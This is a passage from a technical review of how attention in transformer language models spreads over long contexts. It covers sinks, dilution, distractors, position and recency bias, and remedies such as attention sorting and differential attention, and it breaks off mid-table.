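Bansal and colleagues derived a logit margin that guarantees a target a given share of attention even in the worst case, when every other token has the highest logit the margin permits. For a single-token target to get 90% of the attention, the margin must be 13.7 at 100,000 tokens and 16.0 at a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also found that the required margin grows logarithmically with the number of tokens when the irrelevant tokens have random logits.

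An instruction at the beginning of the prompt loses share in the same way. According to *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling long generated texts, if logits have the same distribution at every position, the expected share of a fixed-length opening segment approaches zero as the text grows. A 50-token instruction would get 5% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in one of 100,000. Sinks keep their share longer because their logits are much higher than those of other tokens.

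*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* argues that a sink that takes half of the attention does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand. The sink halves the target's share at both lengths, but that share is already much smaller at a million tokens, so halving it is more likely to make it too small to use.

Two changes to softmax could counter dilution. The first is to multiply the logits by *c* log *N*, where *N* is the number of tokens and *c* is a constant. If the original margin is Δ, the filler's term becomes proportional to $N^{1 - c\Delta}$, which no longer grows with *N* once *c*Δ is at least 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines this method for retrieval from up to a million tokens. The second change is to let weights be exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025)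 proves that α-entmax, a replacement for softmax, can give *k* relevant tokens a weight of 1/*k* each at any length, provided that their margin exceeds a fixed threshold.

Bansal and colleagues also used their bound to argue that written reasoning alone cannot make up for dilution. In a single attention layer, a generated token can carry the target's content only in proportion to how much it attends to the target. Reasoning therefore helps only if at least one generated token attends substantially to the target. This is consistent with the letter-counting experiment of Xue and colleagues, in which the models went through the letters while reasoning.

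*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves that a head with bounded logits cannot keep its attention concentrated as the text grows, but also describes a case where this dilution does no harm. If the value matrix removes the content of the irrelevant tokens, they add nothing to the head's output. The output shrinks but keeps its direction, and a later normalization step can restore its size.

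*Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a case in which accuracy fell much less than the relevant tokens' share of the softmax weight. In a model that passed information through 16 fixed slots, that share fell from 96.2% to 1.4% as the context grew, while accuracy fell from 87.24% to 76.30%.

### The strongest distractor

The share formula treats all distractors in a segment as equal. Ghaffari and colleagues instead looked at the best-matching one. If distractor logits vary randomly, adding distractors raises the chance that at least one matches the query better than the target does.

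Their argument starts with *N* distractors whose logits follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The target's logit is at most γ. If the target's share is below a threshold ρ, the model answers no better than some baseline accuracy $a_0$. One distractor is enough to push the share below ρ if its logit exceeds the target's by more than ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). The chance that none of the *N* distractors does so limits the accuracy:

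$$\text{accuracy} \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Suppose the head needs half the attention on the target, the baseline accuracy is zero, and the target's logit is three standard deviations above the average distractor's. Accuracy is then at most 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000, and practically zero with 10,000.

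The largest of *N* normal variables grows roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so the target's margin over the average distractor must grow at least that fast. With σ = 1, this bound is about 3.0 for 100 distractors, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million.

These margins are much smaller than the logarithmic ones, but the two results are compatible. The square root comes from considering only the strongest distractor, so it gives a margin that is necessary but usually not sufficient, because all the other distractors also take attention. With a million distractors and σ = 1, the sum of their exponentials is so large that a target of the same length as one distractor needs a margin of about 14.3 to get half of the attention.

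The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The distractors' logits are independent and follow the same normal distribution.
- The target's logit has a ceiling that does not rise with the number of distractors.
- One item contains the answer, and one head's attention to it determines whether the model can use it.
- *N* counts only effective distractors, meaning those that could plausibly match the query as well as the target does.

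Ghaffari and colleagues tested the first assumption in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, using a needle prompt with 20, 50 or 100 neutral sentences. They took the logarithm of the attention on each sentence and standardized it, which only approximates a logit. For Gemma, the values were not normally distributed at any length. With 100 sentences, the values were not independent in either model.

The largest value still came close to the predicted $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ in most cases. In Llama it was 93–97% of the prediction. In Gemma it was close with 20 and 100 sentences but far above the prediction with 50 (4.18 compared with 2.80). The prediction rises only from 2.45 to 3.04 between 20 and 100 sentences, so the test cannot distinguish it well from other slow growth. Gemma answered every question correctly, so a rising maximum was not enough to cause errors.

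A test of accuracy gave weaker support. GPT-4o had to find a fact among similar decoys in passages of 100 to 1,000 sentences. It scored 100% with 100 sentences and 80% at each of the three longer lengths, with ten trials per length. The theorem predicts a decline toward the baseline accuracy, but the fitted curve levels off at 78%, which is far too high to be a guessing rate. This may be because the number of effective distractors grew much less than the number of sentences.

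### Competition in trained models

The theory so far holds the margin or its ceiling fixed while the text grows. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) measured what happens in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions from BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts in background text. They kept the supporting fact the same while adding up to about 4,000 tokens of background.

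The number of competing tokens grew about 110-fold, but attention on the fact fell only to 0.435 of its initial value, on average across the models. With a constant margin, the share would fall this little only if the competing tokens had initially received about 1% as much attention as the rest of the prompt. More likely, the added text matched the query less well than the text already there.

The rankings support this explanation. At first, a competing token had about a 45% chance of getting at least as much attention as a token of the fact. With the full background, that chance fell to 17–23%, depending on the model, but there were so many more competitors that about 50 times as many ranked above the fact's tokens. The fraction of the fact's tokens whose weights were among the 64 highest fell by 64 percentage points.

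Mudarisov and colleagues describe this with a simple model. If *K* tokens in a context of *L* tokens are necessary, and each of the others has a probability *p* of outranking the weakest of them, then a head must on average keep

$$K + (L - K)\,p$$

of its highest-ranked tokens to include all the necessary ones. For 20 necessary tokens among 100,000 and *p* = 0.01, that is about 1,020 tokens. The list grows with the context even though the necessary information does not, unless *p* falls in proportion to the context's length.

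One study estimated how many tokens models need by keeping only the highest weights at every token in every head and setting the rest to zero. On 1,024-token texts, allowing prediction loss to rise by 5%, Mistral-7B needed 14 tokens per head and Gemma-7B needed 226. When the remaining weights were rescaled to sum to one, these numbers fell to 8 and 7. Most of Gemma's 226 tokens therefore probably mattered more for the size of the head's output than for any distinct information they held, so the number of tokens with substantial weight doesn't show how many facts a model uses.

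The loss of rank also affected models differently. The average number of tokens ranked above the fact's tokens grew about 52-fold in Qwen-2.5-7B and 55-fold in Gemma-7B, but the number of tokens needed to preserve the answer only doubled in Qwen and grew about 12-fold in Gemma. Attention to the fact was still informative, since it was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 16 combinations of model and background length, though this is only a correlation.

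### Why the first token becomes a sink

Position affects shares through the logits. A sink counts as one more competing segment in the share formula, usually a single token with a very high logit. In the example with 100,000 tokens of neutral filler, a sink whose logit is 5 above the target's adds $e^5/20$, or 7.4, to the sum. The sink then receives 73% of the attention, and the target's share falls from 0.37 to 0.10, even though its margin over the filler is still 8.

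A head's attention weights must sum to one, so unwanted attention has to go somewhere, but this doesn't explain why it goes to the first token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the causal mask. The first token is the only one that every token can attend to, and softmax gives every permitted connection a weight above zero. The first token's content therefore reaches every later token, both directly and through the tokens in between.

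Earlier experiments that they cite fit this account. When each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink stays on the first token of the whole text instead of moving to the first token of each window. When a group of opening tokens can all attend to each other, each of them becomes a sink. Replacing softmax with a function that can give weights of zero reduces sinks.

### Early tokens, recent tokens and depth

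The causal mask can favour early tokens even if no head prefers them. Suppose a text has four tokens and each one splits its attention evenly between itself and all earlier tokens. In the first layer, the fourth token gives each a weight of 0.25. In the next layer the weights are the same, but the vectors it collects are already mixtures, and all of them include content from the first token. Multiplying the layers' weight tables gives each token's cumulative influence on the fourth:

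| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three layers, attention only | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Three layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Wu and colleagues proved that without residual connections, the first token's cumulative influence approaches 100% as layers are added. Real models do not collapse this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to the residual stream, which carries each token's old vector forward with the new content. In the last row of the table, the residual stream preserves much of the fourth token's own content and produces a U-shape. They prove that collapse occurs only if the strength of attention relative to the old vector, summed over layers, grows without limit.

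A test on two trained models compared the theory's predictions with the measured influence of each input token, defined as how strongly the predicted next token's probability responded to small changes in that input token. For BLOOM-176B, the rank correlation between predicted and measured influence across positions was −0.57 when the theory omitted residual connections and 0.91 when it included them. For MPT-7B, it rose from −0.43 to 0.88. The agreement with residual connections is good, but both models use ALiBi, and the theory gives no comparably precise prediction for models that encode position with RoPE.

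Both theories describe influence accumulated across layers, while an attention share comes from one layer's weights. In the table's example, every head spreads its attention evenly, so a researcher who measured shares in the third layer would see no position bias, even though the first token has the most influence after three layers.

Positional encoding instead favors nearby tokens within each layer. ALiBi's penalty makes attention weights fall exponentially with distance. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. Wu and colleagues show that this can also reduce weights with distance, though usually more slowly. Their proof for RoPE considers only its slowest rotation.

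Across several layers, the effects of the mask and the encoding partly cancel. With ALiBi, Wu and colleagues estimate that cumulative influence peaks at a distance of $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens, where *t* is the number of layers and *m* is the penalty per token of distance. With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.5, the peak would be about 49 tokens back. The peak moves toward recent text as the penalty increases and toward the beginning of the prompt as layers are added.

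### Where the theories disagree

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, found that the causal mask can favour recent tokens even without positional encoding, because of LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector to a standard size. After one layer of attention, later tokens have mixed in more of the earlier ones, so they share more content with the reading token. Averaging over more tokens also shortens their vectors, which would cancel this advantage, but LayerNorm removes the difference in length.

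Kim and colleagues ran simulations without learned weights. When they left out LayerNorm, attention shifted toward the first tokens in deeper layers, as Wu and colleagues predict. When they included LayerNorm, attention favoured recent tokens, but the effect was clear only when the input vectors already resembled each other, as they do in trained models. The simulations used ten tokens and left out feed-forward layers and RoPE, so they cannot show which effect is stronger in a full-sized model.

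The two groups that studied residual connections also reached opposite conclusions. Herasimchyk and colleagues concluded that stronger residual connections favour recent tokens because they preserve the reading token's own content. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, residual connections weakened the recency bias because they kept tokens more distinct. Both can be right, since the first result is about cumulative influence and the second is about attention logits. Adding residual connections could make recent text more influential while lowering its attention share.

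Qiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias*, link the high attention to early text to the attention sink at the first token. In their explanation, tokens that attend more to the first token later receive more attention themselves, and early tokens tend to attend to it more because they have few others to attend to. In three 7-billion-parameter models, reducing the attention that the first two documents gave to the first token lowered the attention these documents later received. Increasing it for documents in the middle raised the attention they received. This supports the link, but not the explanation for why early tokens attend more to the first token. As the text grows, the softmax budget only lowers the maximum weight the first token can get, and a late token can still give it nearly all of its attention.

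Training may matter as much as architecture. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while models trained to recall only the last few words did better on the most recent ones. Training on both tasks gave two GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. A one-billion-parameter Llama model recalled almost everything, but began its answers from either end of the list.

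The preference for early words also appeared in a recurrent network, which processes text in order but is not a transformer. It did not appear in T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions. Sinks seem to contribute in transformers, because disrupting the layers that contained them removed the advantage of early words and hardly affected recall of the last few. But this disrupted whole layers, so some of the damage may have come from losing their other functions.

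Wu and colleagues likewise found a U-shaped accuracy curve in small networks when answers in the training data were more common at both ends, but not when they were spread evenly. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that the architecture produces a U-shape in influence even when the data favours no position. The architecture could create this tendency and training could then strengthen or remove it, but none of these experiments separates the two causes in a large language model.

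## Observed attention to the beginning and to recent text

Researchers who measure attention across a long prompt often find high shares at both ends and low shares in the middle. The high shares have several possible explanations, because the beginning contains both the attention sink and the instruction, and the end contains both the question and the most recent documents. To explain why a segment gets a large share, a researcher has to separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content.

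### The target and distractors at the same position

For *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias in Long Context Language Models*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) had GPT-4 write about 500 one-paragraph biographies of fictional people, so that no model could know the answers from its training data. Each prompt opened with an instruction, listed biographies in random order and ended with a question, such as where one of the people was born. Only one biography contained the answer. The others filled the prompt to 1,000, 16,000 or 30,000 tokens, and the longest prompts held about 180 biographies on average.

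Peysakhovich and Lerer measured attention in three open models based on Llama 2, at the step that produced the first token of the answer, and averaged it over all heads and layers. In long prompts, all three models attended most to the documents near the end. Documents near the beginning also got extra attention, but less. The document with the answer, a biography, still got much more attention than a distractor at the same position. They report that this was true even when the model failed to use the biography in its answer.

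A target near the start of the prompt can therefore get less attention than an irrelevant document near the end, even though the heads have matched the target to the question. Comparing the target with a distractor in the same place reveals this match, while comparing the two documents directly would wrongly suggest that the model overlooked the target.

Their remedy, attention sorting, uses this difference to rearrange the prompt:

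1. Run the model for one step and record the attention on each document.
2. Put the documents in order of attention, with the highest last.
3. Repeat the first two steps if necessary, then let the model answer.

Repeating the sort matters because one sort may not move an early target far enough. Suppose the first of ten documents gets 1 unit of attention for its position, the second gets 2, and so on up to 10, and the target gets another 3.5 for its relevance. In second place the target gets 5.5 units, more than the documents in places 1, 3, 4 and 5, so the first sort moves it to fifth place. There it gets 8.5 units, so the second sort moves it to eighth, and a third moves it to the end.

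In the experiments, a model fine-tuned on long-context questions gained little after two sorts, while the other models kept improving for up to five. At 30,000 tokens, sorting more than doubled the accuracy of the models without such training. The best open model matched Claude 2, then a leading long-context model.

Sorting only works when document order does not matter, so it cannot be used on the chapters of a novel. How well it works also depends on how closely the distractors match the question. The biographies were random, so few of them competed with the target. In the invented example, a distractor with a relevance of 4 units would be placed after the target, in the position that gets the most attention.

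### Subtracting the effect of position

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the two effects separately. They paired each question with 10 or 20 Wikipedia passages, one containing the answer, and put the question both before and after them. In Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, average attention per token was highest for passages at the two ends. This pattern remained when they shuffled the passages, so it did not come from the content of particular passages.

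The bias also correlated with the content of wrong answers. Hsieh and colleagues took questions the model got wrong when the target was tenth of 20 passages, and identified the passage worded most like the response. In 526 of 712 cases (74%), that passage was among the ten with the most attention. This doesn't show that attention shaped the answers, because a passage's resemblance to the question could both draw attention and influence the answer.

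Their model treats attention as a sum of two terms:

$$A(d, k) = r_d + b_k + \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is the average attention per token on document *d* at position *k*, $r_d$ is the document's relevance to the question, $b_k$ is the advantage of the position, and ε is noise.

If this is roughly right, a position that gets more attention than another when both are tested with one document should also get more when both are tested with a different document. This was true in 83% of comparisons. Likewise, a document that gets more attention than another at one position should get more at every position, which was true in 72% of comparisons. If the order were random, both figures would be about 50%, so position and relevance both had fairly consistent effects.

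To estimate the advantage of a position, Hsieh and colleagues put the same dummy document there and measured its attention. The dummy is equally irrelevant everywhere, so any difference between positions should come from $b_k$. Subtracting its attention from the real document's leaves the document's relevance, apart from a constant:

$$A(d, k) - A(\text{dummy}, k) \approx r_d - r_{\text{dummy}}$$

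For example, suppose the first, tenth and last documents get attention scores of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.07, and the dummy document gets 0.08, 0.02 and 0.06 in the same positions. Subtracting the dummy's scores leaves 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, so the tenth document, which had the lowest raw attention, now ranks first. This requires an extra run of the model for each position. Zhang and colleagues use a similar method, but they keep the documents and replace the question with "N/A".

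Hsieh and colleagues then ranked the documents by each measure, with the target in the middle of the prompt, and checked how often it was among the top three:

| Ranking | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 30% | 15% |
| Raw attention | 36% | 21% |
| Attention minus the dummy's | 74% | 68% |

Raw attention ranked the target passage only slightly better than chance. Someone relying on it would conclude that the model could hardly distinguish the target from the other passages, even though the attention weights already contained most of the information needed to do so. The weights were averaged over all heads and layers, so selecting retrieval heads first might have improved the raw ranking.

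The sum may be the wrong form, though, because attention weights come from a softmax. If position adds a constant to the attention logit, it multiplies the weight. If relevance then doubles a document's weight, the weight might rise from 0.04 to 0.08 at a favoured position and from 0.01 to 0.02 at an unfavoured one. Subtracting the starting weights would give 0.04 and 0.01, making the same document look four times as relevant at the favoured position. A version of the model using the logarithm of attention fitted about as well as the sum, with a rank correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.76, so the data don't show which form is better.

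Hsieh and colleagues also used the corrected values to rescale the attention on each document in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. With the target in the middle, accuracy rose by 5 to 15 percentage points across two models and two sets of questions. They compared this with attention sorting. The table shows accuracy with 20 documents, averaged over targets in first, tenth and last place:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Attention sorting | Rescaled attention |
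|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, Wikipedia passages | 56.6% | 62.9% | 58.1% |
| Tulu-2-7B, Wikipedia passages | 46.3% | 44.6% | 53.9% |
| Vicuna-7B, fictional biographies | 52.5% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| Tulu-2-7B, fictional biographies | 78.8% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Sorting's largest gain was on the biographies, and its only loss was on the Wikipedia passages. That fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's warning about difficult distractors, because a search system had picked the Wikipedia passages for their similarity to the question. But sorting helped Vicuna on the same passages, so the kind of distractor can't be the whole explanation.

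Rescaling improved all four averages, but it lowered Vicuna's accuracy on the Wikipedia passages from 71.9% to 66.4% when the target came first, because the bias toward the first passage had been improving accuracy in that position.

### What the heads of Mistral-7B attend to

Much of the attention to recent text has little to do with retrieval. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as the model processed 100 excerpts of 2,048 tokens each from four novels. The model had no question to answer and no hidden fact to find.

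He first set aside the attention on sinks, which he defined broadly as the start marker, the first 64 tokens of the excerpt, newlines, and any token that got more than 5% of the excerpt's attention. Together they received 60% of all attention. The rest went to these places:

| Where the attention went | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The reading token itself and the 8 tokens before it | 33.4% |
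| Tokens 9 to 64 back | 19.1% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Repeated text, such as earlier occurrences of the current token | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, quotation marks, numbers and formatting | 5.8% |

More than half of the non-sink attention therefore went to the nearest 64 tokens, including the reading token itself. That is about 21% of all attention, compared with about 7% for distant content words.

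Oskin also tested what each kind of attention was useful for. He turned groups of heads into simple rules for guessing the next token, such as copying the token that followed the current token where the heads attended. He measured how much each rule improved on a forecast from word statistics alone, scoring guesses by how often they agreed with the model's own prediction. Rules based on attention to the reading token, the previous token, or tokens 9 to 16 back added at most 0.08 percentage points. A rule based on 16 heads that attended to distant earlier occurrences of the current word added about 1.6 points.

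The nearby text probably still matters to the model. The meaning of a token such as "bank" depends on its neighbours, and when the tokenizer splits a word, the meaning of each piece depends on the other pieces. Oskin concludes that local heads gather this kind of information for the current token and do not directly predict the next one. When attention is averaged over all heads, a large share on recent text may mostly reflect this gathering of local information, even if the retrieval heads have no preference for recent text.

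Few heads had a single function. For the median head, the most common of Oskin's categories accounted for only 23% of its non-sink attention. A head that retrieves in one prompt may therefore do local processing in another, or even at the next token.

### When sink attention means that a head abstains

Oskin counted a head as abstaining at a token if it gave at least 90% of its attention to sinks. The median head abstained at 3.8% of tokens, and a quarter of the heads abstained at 22.6% or more. Abstaining is interpreted to mean that the head has found nothing useful and that the sink's value vector adds little to its output.

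An experiment by Oskin supports this. In layers 0 and 8, the only ones he tested this way, he took the attention that a head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. This hurt the model's predictions more than switching the head off altogether. In those layers, attention to the sink was less harmful than attention to arbitrary text, as one would expect if the sink lets a head contribute almost nothing.

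The experiment by Luo and colleagues fits the same explanation. Attention to the first token stayed fairly stable whether the documents came from ranks 1–20, 41–60 or 81–100 of the search results, and rose substantially only when the documents were random. A high sink share may therefore indicate that the prompt contains nothing relevant, but it probably can't distinguish a good set of documents from a mediocre one.

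The sink share also varies between layers for reasons unrelated to the question. In the Mistral-7B census it was 84% in layer 2 and 35–39% in layers 0 and 13, so a share of 60% would be low in layer 2 but high in layer 13. The useful comparison is therefore with the same heads on a prompt known to contain the answer.

Oskin's definition includes the first 64 tokens, which in a retrieval prompt often contain the instruction. Using the definition unchanged would discard any real attention to the instruction, so it is better to count the start marker and the instruction separately.

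Sinks can also occur inside the documents. In the model that *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* examines, every document starts with the same token, which takes much of the attention in many heads, so a document's share can be high because of that token. The token contributed less to the output than its attention might suggest. In the layer studied, as the number of documents grew from 500, the length of the token's contribution rose from 0.21 to 0.35 of the total output's length, while the length of the contribution from the wrong documents' content rose from 0.28 to 0.87. Calculating each document's share with and without its first token would show how much the token affects that share.

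### The question is also recent text

The question usually comes last, so a large share of attention on the last 50 tokens may reflect the question's relevance, its nearness to the token attending to it, or the local processing that Oskin describes. The share alone does not distinguish these explanations.

At least part of the attention to recent text would probably be there without a question. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the attention of Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama-3-8B on ordinary Wikipedia text. Averaged over heads, the current token and its nearest neighbours got noticeably more attention than tokens further back. In a retrieval prompt, those neighbours are the question and the answer cue.

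The measurements on biographies avoid this problem because they cover only the documents. More generally, a researcher can measure attention to the last stretch of filler before the question and compare it with attention to equally long stretches further back. If the filler is in random order, consistently higher attention to the last stretch is evidence of recency bias, but higher attention to the question alone is not.

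Another control is to move the same passage through the prompt. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. They placed the target pair at different positions in the list and measured the attention from the question's last token to each pair.

In layer 5, most of the attention went to the start or the end of the prompt wherever the target was, while in layer 15 the attention moved with the target. If the researchers had tested only a target at the end of the list, they would have seen high attention there in both layers and could not have told whether it depended on the target's position.

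Even in the layers where attention followed the target, roughly 15 to 20, the target got more attention at either end of the list than in the middle, and the difference grew as the list got longer. Oskin found distant retrieval in similar layers of Mistral-7B. Of the 16 heads he chose for copying from distant text, 13 were the same whichever half of the novels he used to choose them, and all 13 were in layers 15 to 22. Averaging over all 32 layers would combine these with layers such as layer 5 and make retrieval look more dependent on position than it is.

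Taken together, the controls make some common patterns easier to interpret:

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The question gets a large share, but the last filler gets no more than earlier filler | Attention to the question, or local processing |
| The last filler gets more than similar filler in the middle | Recency bias |
| The target gets more than filler at every position, but its share falls with distance | The heads match the target, and position lowers its weight |
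| The target gets no more than filler at the same position | These heads do not match the target |

Researchers can also separate recency from matching within a single head. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, gave GPT-2 models a list of 500 different tokens in random order, then repeated the list. Each token in the second copy has exactly one match in the first, so the researchers know where attention based on content should go. They removed the scores within 50 tokens of the match and fitted a straight line to the rest. The slope measures how much the head favours later tokens when nothing nearby matches.

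In models trained on Wikipedia text, the slope was zero before training and rose until about the 3,000th training step. Heads near the input tended to favour both ends of the text, while heads near the output favoured recent tokens and also attended to text around the match. But in models trained on larger sets of web text, the scores often followed complicated curves, and Mistry and colleagues did not calculate a slope for them. A single number for recency bias may therefore describe some heads well and others badly.

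### How the format changes the profile

The shape of the profile also depends on how the text is formatted. Chen and colleagues asked models to find the value of a key in a list, and wrote the same keys and values in different formats. One format used standard random identifiers, groups of digits and letters separated by hyphens. Another removed the hyphens.

With 20 pairs in the prompt, the final token's attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B peaked sharply at the beginning and end when the list was in plain text. With the hyphenated identifiers, attention was more even, with more weight on the middle. Llama-2-7B showed the opposite pattern, with peaks at the ends for the hyphenated identifiers and more attention to the middle for plain text.

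In tests with short entries, each model was more accurate with the format that spread its attention more evenly. The attention measurements come only from the last layer, which may have few retrieval heads, so they are weak evidence that the more even attention caused the difference in accuracy. With longer entries, Qwen was more accurate with plain text (94.9%, compared with 85.4%), but Chen and colleagues did not measure attention in that setting.

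Replacing the hyphens with ampersands lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 81.0% to 10.2%. The way models divide text into tokens may partly explain how such a small change could have such a large effect. In Qwen, separators that produced more tokens tended to give lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.82. But Llama 2 produces the same number of tokens for many of these separators, and its accuracy still changed.

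A U-shaped profile is therefore not a fixed property of a model. If a researcher compares a prompt of web pages with one of database records, a change in the share of attention at either end could come from the formatting. The same problem affects the dummy document in Hsieh and colleagues' method, which should look like the documents whose positions it stands for.

### Recency bias and the recency gap

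Papers often use "recency bias" to describe accuracy as well as attention. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) placed the record containing the answer at different positions in tool outputs of 80,000 tokens, and reported a recency bias because models did better when the record came later. The variation in performance by position ranged from 5% for GPT-4o to 75% for Mistral Large. These results measure behaviour, so this report calls the pattern a recency gap.

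*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* calculates the gap by counting the last quarter of the context as late and the first quarter as early. In the paper's four very small models, the gap and the attention on the sink changed independently.

The same model can have a positive gap on one task and a negative one on another. These are the gaps in the experiments of Hsieh and colleagues with 20 documents and unmodified attention, calculated here from the first and last positions only:

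| Model | Wikipedia passages | Fictional biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | −21.3 points | +6.5 points |
| Tulu-2-7B | −10.4 points | +15.4 points |

The order of the distractors might explain the change of sign, which a fixed preference for one end of the prompt can't. The Wikipedia passages were in order of decreasing similarity to the question, so when the target came last, the most similar distractor came first, where Vicuna's responses depended on it heavily. The biographies were in random order, so the first one was rarely a strong distractor.

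*Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using retrieved passages. In all six combinations of model and test, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher when the target passage came first than when it came last. In most cases, accuracy was similar for targets in the middle and at the end, so there was little sign of the usual rise at the end.

The size of the gap can also depend on how the question refers to the target. Oskin hid an item among three distractors of the same form. When the question named the item with the same word as the text, Mistral-7B found it about nine times in ten at a distance of 32,000 tokens. When the question described the item without sharing any content words with the text, the models he tested were right at least nine times in ten at 1,000 tokens, but almost never at 32,000. A test that uses the same words in the question and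 the target could therefore miss a large recency gap.

A model's attention can also favour recent text when its answers do not. In the letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues, the final token still attended strongly to the last letter after the model had written out its reasoning. This attention no longer limited the answer, because the model had already used the earlier letters while reasoning.

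Accuracy and attention share are most useful when measured on the same prompts. Suppose accuracy is higher for targets late in the prompt. If the target's share of attention also rises toward the end, and neutral filler at the same positions shows a similar rise, recency bias is a plausible cause. If the target's share in the retrieval heads is the same at the beginning and end of the prompt, the cause is more likely to be a distractor or later processing of the content those heads collected.

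## Comparisons between architectures and training methods

Researchers who propose a new kind of attention often measure the target's share of attention alongside accuracy, and argue that their model retrieves better because it attends more to the target. These comparisons are harder to interpret than comparisons between two prompts in one model, because a new architecture can change what an attention weight means and can also improve other parts of the model.

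### Differential attention

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Transformer*, argued that ordinary transformers give too much attention to irrelevant context, which they called attention noise. In their design, each head computes two sets of softmax weights from separate queries and keys, and subtracts a scaled copy of one set from the other:

$$w_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} - \lambda\,\beta_{ij}$$

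Here α are the main weights, β are the subtracted weights, and λ is a learned number. At the start of training, λ is 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in deep layers. If a filler token gets similar weights in both sets, most of its weight cancels, while a target that gets a high weight only in the main set keeps most of it.

They compared an ordinary and a differential model, each with about 3 billion parameters. The prompts contained up to six needles, each giving a "magic number" for a different city, and the question asked for one or two of the numbers. The other needles were distractors. Cang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DINT Transformer*, reported the attention shares at five depths, where 0% is the start of the context and 100% the end, and added their own variant, DINT:

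| Depth of target | Target: ordinary | Target: differential | Target: DINT | Noise: ordinary | Noise: differential | Noise: DINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

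These are the accuracies in contexts of 4,000 tokens, averaged over the five depths:

| Needles in the prompt | Numbers requested | Ordinary | Differential | DINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With one needle, all three models had perfect accuracy. If the ordinary model's share of attention on the needle was as low in that test as in the table, 3–9% was enough for retrieval without distractors. With six needles, the differential model was 30 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary model. Each accuracy figure comes from 250 trials, so chance can't explain that gap, but it could explain the 3-point gap between the differential model and DINT.

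The target's share of attention also rises in all three models as the target moves toward the end of the context. The share tripled from the first depth to the last in the ordinary model and grew by half in the differential model, but the differential model's rise was larger in percentage points (13 compared with 6). The differential model therefore shows less recency bias in relative terms but more in absolute terms.

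In a harder test with eight needles and up to 64,000 tokens, the differential model's accuracy advantage was largest for targets in the first half of the context. Its share of attention on the target was also 9 to 10 times the other model's there, compared with about 4.5 times at later depths. Finding both advantages largest at the same positions is better evidence of a link between attention and accuracy than the averages alone, though the long-context models had extra training.

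### Can negative weights be shares?

Unlike softmax weights, differential weights sum to 1 − λ, and some can be negative. Researchers have to rescale them before comparing them with softmax shares, and the method can change the result considerably. This invented example uses λ = 0.8:

| Segment | Main weights | Subtracted weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Filler, first half | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
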